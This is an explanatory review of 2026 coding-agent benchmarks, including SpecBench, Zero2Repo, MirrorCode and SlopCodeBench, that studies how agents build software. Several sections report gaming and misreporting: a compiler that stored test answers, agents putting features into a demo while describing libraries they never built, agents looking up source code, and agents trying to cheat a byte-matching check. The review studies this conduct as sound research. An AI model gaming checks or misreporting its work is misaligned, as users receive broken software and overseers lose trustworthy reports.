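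### Systems that never started properly

In Mercor's study, most builds at least had a working login, but *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often failed much earlier. Its 30 tasks are business systems with specifications averaging 4,363 lines, using eight programming languages and six kinds of database in total. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 20.7%.

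A review of 480 parts of the systems that two agents had built found that the software never ran stably in 63.5% of cases and was accessible but structurally incomplete in another 32.1%. Business logic was the main obstacle in only 3.8%. Some agents also did little work before stopping. In one harness, GPT-5.4 averaged 36 steps and about seven minutes.

Newer models probably account for part of the difference from Mercor's results. SaaSBench also has longer specifications and more complicated combinations of software, so more can go wrong before a user can log in. But the same kinds of products were difficult in both studies. Ren and colleagues found that agents did consistently worse on commerce and finance, and on collaborative tools such as shared calendars, than on infrastructure.

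### Vibe Code Bench

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tested "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an agent without reading the code. Agents had up to five hours to build a web application from a short, non-technical description. A browser agent then tested each application by working through tasks such as creating an account and publishing a post. In March 2026 the best of 16 models, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of these tests.

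Missing features caused 46.7% of the failures in applications that started. Login or permission problems caused 20.4%, and incorrect data or server logic caused only 1.9%. This pattern appears to be the opposite of Mercor's findings, though much of the difference may come from the grader. The browser agent works as one user at a time and can't inspect the database, so it would miss errors such as a shop selling the last item in stock twice.

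In 14.8% of the failures on Vibe Code Bench, the application blocked something it should have allowed, while Mercor's tests often found applications allowing something they should have blocked. A tester who follows only legitimate steps will mostly find permission rules that are too strict.

Models that used a browser more while building generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 16 models. GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per application and passed 53.5% of the tests, compared with 9.4 calls and 37.9% for the related GPT-5.2-Codex. Better models may just test their work more, so forcing a weak model to open a browser more often might not raise its score much.

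The verdicts also depend heavily on which model is used as the browser agent. When Tran and colleagues compared agents' verdicts with those of human testers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the testers on 86% of steps and GPT-5.2 on only 36%. Mercor published no such comparison, so its browser scores are less certain than its server scores.

Results on Vibe Code Bench have improved quickly. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first as of 3 December with 83.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.2%. Moonshot AI's Kimi models rose from 17.5% for K2.5 in March to 71.5% for K3.1 Pro. Grading has also become stricter, and since 23 November an application has had to complete every step of a test to pass it, up from 90%. A second model now discards failures that the browser agent caused, but all scores still fell when Vals AI regraded existing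 applications under the new rules.

On average, Claude Fable 5.2 spent $22 and 41 minutes of the available five hours on each application. No model consistently delivered applications that passed every test. The newest results don't break down failures by type, and Mercor tested none of the three leading models, so it is unknown whether their applications would still sell the last lamp twice.

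## SpecBench: passing visible tests without meeting the specification

Mercor kept its tests from the agents until the work was finished. In practice, people usually give an agent some tests, or tell it to write some, and leave it to work until they pass. SpecBench, a benchmark that researchers at the company Weco AI released in May 2026, measures how much worse a program built this way does on tests that the agent never saw. (An unrelated benchmark with the same name tests how well agents reason about specifications.)

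### Testing features singly and together

In SpecBench, agents have to write 30 programs from scratch. The reference versions range from a 1,500-line JSON parser to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. The other programs include a spreadsheet engine, a Game Boy emulator and a version of Git.

Each task comes with a specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would, and the researchers designed them to add no new requirements. Across all tasks there are about 1,750 visible tests and 2,750 hidden ones. A program's score is the difference between its two pass rates:

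gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Suppose an agent has to write a database. A company stores its employees in one table and its departments in another, and a manager asks for the name of every department with more than ten employees. The database has to join the two tables, group the employees by department name and discard groups of ten or fewer. The visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, so the agent writes a separate piece of code for each, and all three work. In the manager's query, however, the grouping code can't find the department's name, because the joining code passed on only the employee columns.

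If this database passes all 40 visible tests but only 14 of 40 hidden ones, its gap is 100% − 35%, or 65 points. One SQL database in the study had these pass rates for the same reason.

A small gap doesn't mean a program is good. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and some compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all. When the visible score is close to 100%, the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests the program fails.

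### Large gaps behind nearly perfect scores

SpecBench reports about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source harness that works with many models. Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code used Opus 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models. An agent had ten minutes for each step, or twenty for compilers, and a search over many steps typically took two to four hours.

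The strongest agents passed nearly all the visible tests. But Claude Code's pass rate was roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, which means it failed close to half of them. Weaker models had similar visible scores and much lower hidden ones, so the visible scores barely distinguished the models.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points among the small tasks and 100 among the large ones, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden test. According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 points with every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27 points, and that figure is for the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of the gaps exceed. The typical gap may grow more slowly.

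The kernel has about 73 times as much code as the JSON parser. At 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, the 90th percentile would rise by about 50 points over that range. But the fit has an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and two programs of the same length can have very different gaps.

Size may not be the cause, either. Agents may do worse on large programs partly because the visible tests cover so little of them. The JSON parser has 45 visible tests, or one for every 33 lines of its reference version, while the kernel has 36, or one for about every 3,000 lines. The programming language also differs, since seven of the nine smallest tasks use Python and all nine of the largest use C or Go. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to keep the language and test density the same.

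### A compiler that memorized its tests

The most extreme program in the study was a C compiler, written by Codex, that looked up stored results instead of compiling. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. When given a program, Codex's compiler looked for it in the table and produced code that printed the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

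The faulty database also has a large gap, but each of its features works on new queries that use only that feature. A programmer could repair the database by giving the features a shared record of tables and columns, but would have to rewrite the memorizing compiler from scratch.

The researchers inspected a selection of programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, programs with isolated features, programs that missed edge cases, and deliberate exploits such as the memorizing compiler. Deliberate exploits were rare, and isolated features and missed edge cases accounted for much more of the gap. Weaker models produced more programs with isolated features.

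SpecBench also tested the C compiler that sixteen Claude agents had written in Carlini's experiment. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined several features. Nearly all its failures came from invalid programs, which it compiled instead of reporting an error. For example, it accepted a call that gave three numbers to a function that takes two.

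SpecBench presents this as evidence that careful human guidance doesn't prevent the problem, but Carlini's agents mostly worked unattended. The result does show that, at least for the compiler task, some hidden tests check a separate skill. The C language requires compilers to reject invalid programs, but doing so isn't a combination of features from the visible tests.

The 14.5-point gap may also understate this compiler's weakness. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 come from a GCC test suite that the compiler already passed in full. If it passed all 150 again, it passed only about 66% of the rest, and its gap on those was about 31 points.

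### More searching and more tests

SpecBench compares three ways of letting an agent try more versions. The Ralph loop improves one version after another. Autoresearch works similarly but keeps the best version so far. AIDE, which several of the researchers had helped develop, writes several drafts and branches out from the promising ones. Longer searches didn't reliably shrink the gap, and the choice of method affected it less than the choice of model.

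The memorizing compiler shows that a longer search can produce a worse program. Earlier in the same AIDE search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the table of stored answers instead because it scored higher on the visible tests, even though it didn't work as a compiler at all.

In an earlier study, the same researchers had agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. After 10 steps, 26.4% of the tasks showed a gain on the visible measure but none in realistic use. The share rose to 57.8% after 100 steps. Some of these cases may not be exploits, because the visible measure was the speed of the small program alone, while the hidden one was the speed of training a whole model with it. If the small program takes 1% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 0.5% of that time,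 which random variation could easily hide.

In that study, the agent also reviewed its own history for signs of cheating. When it did so after each improvement, the rate of false gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of scheduling and packing problems.

SpecBench also gave agents better visible tests, including some that combined features. The SQL database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth nine points, so in a single build the improvement would amount to about three tests. The C compiler's gap grew by 25 points. The researchers think the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once in code whose parts depend closely on each other. The gap barely changed on several other tasks.

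Another option is to let the agent check its program against the hidden tests without seeing them. In *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of server programs, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 2 of 56 tasks without this feedback and 7 with it. The agent learned only whether its program passed and, if not, the stage at which it failed. So little information makes it hard to memorize answers, but the agent still failed 49 tasks.

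### Whether the gap measures cheating

SpecBench classifies the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking. It argues that a genuine agent, given the specification and the visible tests, could write a program that also passes the hidden tests, so an agent that doesn't must have pursued the visible tests at the expense of the user's goal.

This works only if a genuine agent is very good at programming. Suppose each feature of a program behaves correctly 95% of the time, and errors in different features are independent. A visible test that uses one feature passes 95% of the time, and a hidden test that uses five features passes 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The gap is 18 points even though the agent took no shortcuts. If the agent then fixes the few visible failures and changes little else, the gap approaches 23 points.

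Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, objects that SpecBench does not separate deliberate exploits from ordinary failures. He demonstrates the problem with three scripted runs of a small record-keeping task in which an agent must check six orders against delivery records. The agent's visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked as complete.

- In the first run it works through all six orders, makes mistakes in three and marks all six as complete.
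- In the second it checks only three and marks all six as complete.
- In the third it checks three and removes the others from the list.

Every run has a visible score of 100% and gets half the orders right, so the gap is 50 points each time. To tell the runs apart, Kezendirane undoes the suspicious action and recalculates the visible score. Restoring the missing orders to the list lowers one exploit's score to 50%, and removing the unsupported marks does the same for the other. The honest run stays at 100% because there is nothing to undo. The same approach would expose the memorizing compiler, which would pass no tests without its table of answers, but the database has no such table to remove.

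Part of the disagreement is about what "reward hacking" means. If it covers any misleadingly high score, the database qualifies whatever the agent intended. But the remedy depends on whether the agent decided to store the answers or couldn't design a shared structure. A monitor that watches for stored answers could help only with the first problem, and better design advice only with the second.

Bad tests can also cause a gap. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing code, in July 2026 and judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. Some hidden tests enforced requirements the agent had never received. *BackendForge* guards against this with a review agent that rejects any hidden test the specification doesn't support.

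Researchers can measure gaming more directly by setting tests that no honest program can pass, so any agent that passes must have gamed them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) explains how the benchmark ImpossibleBench does this, by changing an expected answer to a wrong one or adding a check that contradicts another. This method doesn't show how often agents game tests they could pass honestly, which are the usual kind in a new project.

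Another method is to read the record of the run, as Desai and colleagues did for SWE-Marathon. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a language-model judge with hidden tests on short programming problems. The judge detected clear cases of reward hacking very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

The record sometimes also contains the agent's own comments. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs that two judges had both labelled as reward hacking. In 404 of them (59%), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. Such comments are much better evidence of intent than a difference between two pass rates, but the agent's motives remain unclear in the other 41% of runs.

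The distinction also affects what to expect from newer models. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, which makes sense if most of the gap comes from poor integration. Cursor found the opposite trend in Claude models when it measured how much agents gained from access to known fixes for existing codebases. Claude Opus 4.6 gained less than one point, while Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting gained 9 to 14. OpenAI's models didn't show the same increase. Both trends can be real, because a more capable model is better at integrating features and also better at finding available answers.

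### A finished demo and an unused library

An agent can also pass every test, including ones whose code it can't read, without delivering what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table written for React, a system for building web pages. Starting without any project code, the agents had to rebuild the table as a library for Angular, a rival system. A library is code that other programs can reuse. Testing it requires a demo, a small application that uses the library and provides something to click on in the browser.

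The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot agent nine times each with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and graded the resulting libraries with 222 browser tests. In six runs the agents had no access to the tests, and their libraries passed between 148 and 189. In the other twelve the agents could run the tests, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. In eleven of these runs the agents ran the tests, and their libraries passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth the agent never used them, and its library passed 161.

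In seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, however, the agent wrote at least one of four main features, such as sorting rows or resizing columns, directly into the demo instead of having the demo use the library. Some of these libraries contained an unused version of the feature, and others lacked it. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, though the agent reported in its final message that it had implemented the requested table with sorting, selection and resizing.

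Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the library's resizing code in two projects that had passed all 222 tests. The Opus 4.7 project then failed 12 of its 29 resizing tests. The GPT-5.5 project still passed all 29, because its demo ran its own copy of the resizing code.

SpecBench's formula wouldn't detect this fault, because even many more hidden tests that clicked through the same demo would probably pass too. A better check would be to build a second application with the library, since that is presumably what the user wants it for.

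The instructions made some difference. In half of the runs with tests, the prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". With that warning, Opus 4.7 used its library properly in all three runs. When the prompt left out the warning and some other guidance, it did so in one of three. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in every run that used the tests, with or without the warning. There were only three runs of each kind, all on one task, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

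Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were sound and a correct library would have passed them all. They are unsure whether the agents lacked integrity or competence. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it was deliberately trying only to pass the tests. The researchers see signs of incompetence in the final messages, where agents described complete libraries that they hadn't built, apparently without realizing it. But an agent that knew it hadn't built the library could have written the same message.

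## Rebuilding known software from a written specification

Ordinary mistakes probably explain much of the gap that SpecBench measures. They are easier to study when the agent has no visible tests to aim at and its specification covers everything the hidden tests check. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) creates these conditions by having agents rebuild existing open-source projects from a written description, starting with an empty workspace.

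### Seventeen projects and no visible tests

The description has two parts. A requirements document states what the software must do, including in unusual cases. An interface contract specifies the names of its functions and commands so that the hidden tests can call them. The agent decides how to organize and write the code.

One task is to write a program that reads TOML, a format for settings files. Computers usually store 0.1 only approximately, so a developer can supply a function that keeps decimals exact. The program must pass decimals to that function, but not whole numbers. If the function returns a list, the program must raise an ordinary value error instead of the special error for invalid TOML. A program that raises the wrong error would still read almost every settings file correctly, but it would score zero if a hidden test covers that rule.

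Language models wrote the specifications and tests from the original code. A task entered the benchmark only if an adapted copy of the original passed every test and deliberately broken versions failed. Agents couldn't reach code-hosting sites or install the original project. When *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark, gave agents internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of judge models flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, mostly for looking up the source code.

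In Zero2Repo, the agent has two hours and submits its work by writing a one-line file in a set location. The grader copies the workspace to a fresh environment without a network connection and runs between 80 and 585 hidden tests, depending on the task. The program must pass all of them.

Each of 18 pairs of model and harness attempted each task once, for 306 runs in total. They solved 134 and failed 172.

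| Model | Harness | Solved | Graded, failed | No complete grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | OpenCode | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | OpenCode | 9 | 6 | 2 |
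| Grok 4.7 | Cursor | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenCode | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | OpenCode | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Hy4 Preview | OpenCode | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenCode | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Step 5 Preview | OpenCode | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | OpenCode | 1 | 10 | 6 |

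GPT-6 Astra in Codex took 4 hours and 13 minutes for all 17 tasks, about 15 minutes each, and left most of its allotted time unused. It failed only the YAML program, which reads and writes another settings format, and the navigation filter, which estimates position from sensor readings. No agent solved the navigation filter, though the best attempt passed 316 of its 320 tests. The list has no model from Anthropic's Fable line because Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes refused on safety grounds while the researchers were preparing the tasks.

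### Near misses

Most of the graded failures came close to passing. Of the 121, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, 80 passed at least 95%, and 23 passed at least 99%. Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode passed 387 of 388 tests for a program that detects formulaic prose, but scored zero on that task.

With so many tests, even a very reliable agent will often fail at least one. Suppose a program has 388 requirements and the agent meets each with probability 0.998, independently of the others. The chance of meeting them all is 0.998³⁸⁸, or about 46%. At 0.99 per requirement, the chance falls to 2%. To have a 90% chance of meeting them all, the agent could fail only about one requirement in 3,700.

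Real failures aren't independent, which improves the odds of a perfect program. Suppose the 388 tests fell into 97 groups of four that always passed or failed together, and each group passed with probability 0.998. The average score would still be 99.8%, but the chance of passing every test would rise to 82%.

Some of the results suggest such groups. GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Opus 5.5 in both of its harnesses each passed 505 of the 507 tests for the YAML program. They may all have missed the same rule, which two tests check. Some groups may be much larger. On a tool that handles large files in Git, GPT-6 Sol passed 96% of the tests in OpenCode and 30% in Codex. The lower score seems more likely to come from a fault in one part that most of the tests depend on than from hundreds of separate mistakes.

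Software that fails only a few tests can still have a serious fault. GLM-5.3 failed three of the 258 tests for a library that signs data so that other programs can detect tampering. The failures might affect only a rarely used option, or they might mean the library accepts forged data. Yang, Shi and colleagues haven't yet traced failed tests to their causes, so the scores don't distinguish trivial faults from dangerous ones.

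Zero2Repo argues that agents could find the remaining faults before submitting, since the specification states all the required behaviour. But an agent's own tests may have the same gaps as its code. A fresh agent that goes through the specification rule by rule might have a better chance of finding the faults, although Zero2Repo didn't test this.

### Runs without a complete grade

In the other 51 failures, the grader never produced a complete result. The agent ran out of time in 28 runs, exited without submitting in 19, and hit a token limit while reasoning in 3. In the remaining run, something interrupted the hidden tests.

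Ten of the 18 pairs had no such runs, and five pairs account for 45 of the 51. Qwen3.8 Max, the most extreme case, submitted six programs, all of which passed every test. It ran out of time on ten other tasks and exited one without submitting. Kimi K3 solved five tasks, but it ran out of time only once and submitted 11 programs that failed. More time might help Qwen3.8 Max considerably but would probably do little for Kimi K3.

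An agent can run out of time without being stuck, because providers run their models at different speeds. Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used similar numbers of tokens over the 17 tasks, 218 million and 232 million, but Qwen3.8 Max took more than 29 hours and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took just over four. With a limit on tokens instead of hours, the two models would have had roughly the same chance to finish.

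The 19 missing submissions came from four models, including eight from Step 5 Preview and six from Seed 2.1 Turbo. The instructions warned agents that ending the session did not count as submitting. Some agents may have finished the program without writing the one-line file. Others may have stopped partway, for example by writing a message about the next step without a tool call, which ends the run in a basic agent loop. Nobody graded what they left in the workspace, so it's unclear how often each happened.

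A user who returned to a finished program would hardly care that a marker file was missing, but a half-finished program would be a real failure. A harness could catch both cases by checking for the file when the agent tries to exit and sending the agent back to work if it's missing. This wouldn't repair a near miss, because the check doesn't reveal which rule the agent overlooked.

Yang, Shi and colleagues suggest using their tasks to train models, with the all-or-nothing result as the reward. A model would then get zero whether it missed one rule or never submitted anything, even though it needs to learn different things from the two mistakes.

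### Harness differences and famous projects

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol each solved three more tasks in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenCode, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved three more in OpenCode than in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Changing the harness changed Claude Sonnet 5.5's total by one task.

An all-or-nothing score can turn a tiny difference in the code into a large difference in rank. GPT-6 Astra passed three fewer of the 17 tasks in OpenCode than in Codex, a difference of 18 percentage points. Yet out of 5,791 hidden tests across all the tasks, it failed 20 in OpenCode and 14 in Codex. The failures in OpenCode were spread over more programs, so three more tasks counted as failed.

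Chance could also explain the gap, since each pair attempted each task only once. GPT-6 Astra solved four tasks only in Codex and one only in OpenCode. If the harness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time.

The choice of projects probably raises the scores. The researchers deliberately took the first 11 tasks from well-known projects that are very likely in models' training data, such as Click, a library for building command-line programs. They renamed each project (Click became "Optlyn"), but a model may still recognize the design and have memorized parts of the code.

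Agents succeeded in 51% of their attempts at these 11 tasks and 31% at the other six, which seem to come from more obscure projects. The six also include the navigation filter and use different programming languages, so memory may explain only part of the difference. Well-known projects could also be hard to rebuild, and only two of the 18 pairs succeeded with Click.

### NL2Repo-Bench and earlier failures

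In December 2025, *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 104 Python libraries and found them much further from rebuilding whole projects. The agent received an empty workspace and a description averaging 18,800 tokens, with no limit on steps. The hidden tests were each library's original tests.

The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, passed 40.2% of the tests on average, although the abstract gives the figure as "below 40%". It passed 25.1% on libraries of at least 4,000 lines. No agent fully rebuilt more than five of the 104 libraries.

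The harness made little difference here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged between 39.2% and 40.2% in three harnesses and fully rebuilt three or four libraries in each. This is compatible with the larger gaps in Zero2Repo, because an average over 104 tasks with partial credit varies much less by chance than an all-or-nothing score over 17 tasks.

*NL2Repo-Bench* also measured how often agents declared the work finished within 100 turns ("early termination") and how often they never declared it finished ("non-finish"). Non-finishes usually happened because the agent stopped to ask the user something or ran out of time.

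| Model | Early termination | Non-finish |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% |

GPT-5 tended to set up part of a library and then ask whether to continue, with nobody there to answer. Qwen3-Thinking more often declared that it was done. Ding and colleagues suspect that it reached this conclusion by reasoning about the code without running it. Their hypothesis is consistent with Qwen3-Thinking making fewer tool calls than any other model.

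The 100-turn threshold is a crude measure of stopping too soon, because an efficient agent might need only 80 turns for a small library. GPT-5 averaged 78 turns and still passed more tests than GLM-4.6, which averaged 139. But stopping early did limit the results, since scores rose steadily as the researchers raised the cap on turns from 50 to 200.

Many programs also failed before the tests reached their main logic. The files in a Python library load one another, so loading fails if the agent puts a file in the wrong folder or leaves out the small file that marks a folder as part of the library. Every test that needs the affected file then fails, even if the code inside is correct. In other cases the agent defined a function with different arguments from those the tests used. The researchers don't report how common each fault was.

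The strongest agents in Zero2Repo no longer have these basic problems. All their runs ended in a graded submission, and their programs passed nearly every test. The two benchmarks use different projects, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the improvement exactly.

### What a working original adds

Even a careful specification can be ambiguous. *MirrorCode*, which the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, reduces this problem by also giving the agent the program it has to rebuild. The agent can run the original with any input and see what it prints, but can't read its code or go online. The new program must print exactly the same output.

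If the agent rebuilding the TOML reader had the original program, it could pass it a function that returns a list and see which error appeared. It could also generate thousands of settings files, run both programs on each and investigate every difference. Carlini's agents used GCC in a similar way to find faults in their C compiler. An agent with only a specification can generate the same files, but has to work out the correct result for each one itself.

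MirrorCode's agents also receive documentation, a set of visible tests and a tool that scores their program on those tests. Epoch AI withholds about a third of the tests, so an agent can't succeed by storing answers.

The benchmark appeared in April 2026 and a fuller version followed in June. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that 17 of the benchmark's 25 programs had at least one perfect reconstruction and four more had one that passed over 99% of the tests. These counts use the best result for each program from many attempts by several models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The hardest program was ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

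Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line program for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command for editing dates. Access to a working original helps an agent avoid this kind of error only if the agent runs the command in it.

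Training data could have helped here too, because the programs are open source. Epoch AI checked how well models remembered each one. Agents rebuilt several programs the models showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they did show signs of having memorized, so memorization can't explain all the results.

Access to the original program isn't enough by itself for agents to rebuild it. *ProgramBench*, released in May 2026, gave agents 200 programs with their documentation but no tests. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any of them. The best model, Opus 4.7, passed 95% of the benchmark's tests on only 3% of the tasks.

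The same model was far more successful on MirrorCode, perhaps because it worked much longer there. On *ProgramBench*, Opus 4.7 stopped after an average of 93 of the 1,000 calls allowed and spent $3.81 per task. It had no visible tests, so it couldn't see from a score that the program was still incomplete. But some of *ProgramBench*'s programs are also very large, with up to 2.7 million lines of code, so the comparison can't show how much the visible tests helped on MirrorCode. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had fully rebuilt nine of the 200 programs, including SQLite and FFmpeg, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026).

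### Code that runs but gives wrong answers

An original program also helps find faults that don't cause a crash. Suppose an agent is translating a Python calendar library into JavaScript. The library numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. To find the day three days before Monday, it subtracts 3 from 0 and takes the remainder after dividing by 7. In Python the answer is 4, which is Friday. The same expression in JavaScript gives −3, which doesn't match any day. The program keeps running and may print a blank where the day should be.

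*RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such faults occur. Agents had to rewrite parts of Python libraries in JavaScript, and parts of C and C++ libraries in Rust. Each of the 600 tasks came with a description of the functions and four worked examples. A program passed only if its output matched the original's exactly in every hidden test case.

About 40% of the programs that ran gave wrong output. Crashes while running were uncommon, so checking only that a program ran would have missed much of the problem. Some programs failed the four examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues think the agents lost track of the examples as the run grew longer. The best pass rate was 54.7%, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved on the JavaScript tasks.

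The researchers then added a testing agent. It wrote new inputs, ran the original library on them to get the correct outputs, and reported to the coding agent where the rebuilt version's outputs differed. With two rounds of this, DeepSeek V3.1's pass rate on the JavaScript tasks rose from 26% to 43% in one harness and from 44% to 52% in another. Some of the gain may come from the extra rounds of work, since the researchers didn't test agents with the same number of rounds but without the original library's outputs.

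A reviewer without such answers can approve wrong code for weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how the developer Maurice Heumann had agents reconstruct the source code of a 2009 *Call of Duty* game. The agents could inspect the finished game's machine code, which MirrorCode's agents can't do with their originals. Even so, the code from the first month was easy to read but wrong, with some logic missing and some invented. A reviewing agent approved it because it had no objective standard to apply and was influenced by the coding agents' comments justifying their changes.

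Heumann then added a script that compared each rebuilt function with the original, byte by byte. At first, the agents tried to cheat this check too. After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original. Heumann's team had also tried to salvage the first four weeks of code, which took longer than starting again would have.

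## SlopCodeBench: what happens when agents keep extending their own code

Heumann's team ran into the difficulty of building on bad code. Benchmarks that grade a program only once, when it is finished, can't measure this difficulty because nobody has to extend the program afterwards. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents build a program in stages, extending their own earlier code each time. The researchers track the code's structure as well as whether the program works. "Slop" in the title is slang for large amounts of poor code.

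### Building a program in stages

The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints in total. At a problem's first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets new requirements and the folder as it left it, with no repairs to the code. The harness starts a fresh session every time, so the agent can't see the earlier conversation and has to work out from the code what it did before.

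The specifications describe only what the program does when someone runs it or sends it a request, so the agent chooses the internal structure. The tests are hidden, and the agent sees only a description and a few examples. Tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so new requirements add to the old ones instead of contradicting them. Most models took between 6 and 15 minutes per checkpoint, or roughly an hour per problem.

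In one problem, the agent builds a program that searches source code. The first checkpoint requires only text searches in Python files, such as finding every occurrence of "TODO:". The second adds JavaScript and C++. A single function that opens each file and looks for the text can handle both checkpoints.

The third checkpoint requires searches by code structure. A user can write `print($X)`, where `$X` stands for any one piece of code, and the program has to find both `print(total)` and `print(max(a, b))`. Ordinary text patterns can't reliably match closing brackets to opening ones, so the program now needs a separate parser for each language to turn code into a tree of nested parts. The fourth checkpoint adds more selective rules and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

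Suppose the agent has written separate Python, JavaScript and C++ branches in the code that matches, the code that selects and the code that fixes. That makes nine branches, and the last checkpoint requires nine more because it adds three languages. If all three parts shared one way of handling any language's tree, the agent would mainly have to add three parsers. In one actual solution, a single function for finding matches had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule.

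But at the first checkpoint the agent doesn't know that more languages will follow. A general design would be wasted effort for a user who only ever wants to search Python files. Every problem in SlopCodeBench gets extended, so the benchmark favours designs that allow for change.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's logic sits in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which starts at 1 for a function with no branches and rises by one for each point where the code can take a different path, such as an "if" or a loop. Each function gets a mass, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

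mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

The square root makes length count for less than complexity. Here is a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 6 | 25 | 30 |
| C | 12 | 100 | 120 |

Only C is above the threshold, so erosion is 120 ÷ 166, or 0.72. If the agent adds a feature to C, raising its complexity to 20 and its length to 144 lines, C's mass doubles to 240 and erosion rises to 240 ÷ 286, or 0.84.

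The agent could instead have split the original C into two 50-line functions with complexities of 6 and 7. Erosion would then be zero, although the program's branching logic would be the same. The threshold also makes the measure change abruptly in small programs. Lowering C's complexity from 12 to 10 would reduce erosion from 0.72 to zero.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

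verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both ÷ all lines

The flags come from 137 rules that match patterns such as single-use variables or needless checks for an empty list. If a 1,000-line program has 250 flagged lines and 120 duplicated ones, and 40 lines are both, its verbosity is 330 ÷ 1,000, or 0.33. A program can be verbose without being eroded, for example if it contains twenty copies of the same simple function.

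### New mistakes and inherited ones

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved any problem all the way through. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of the checkpoints.

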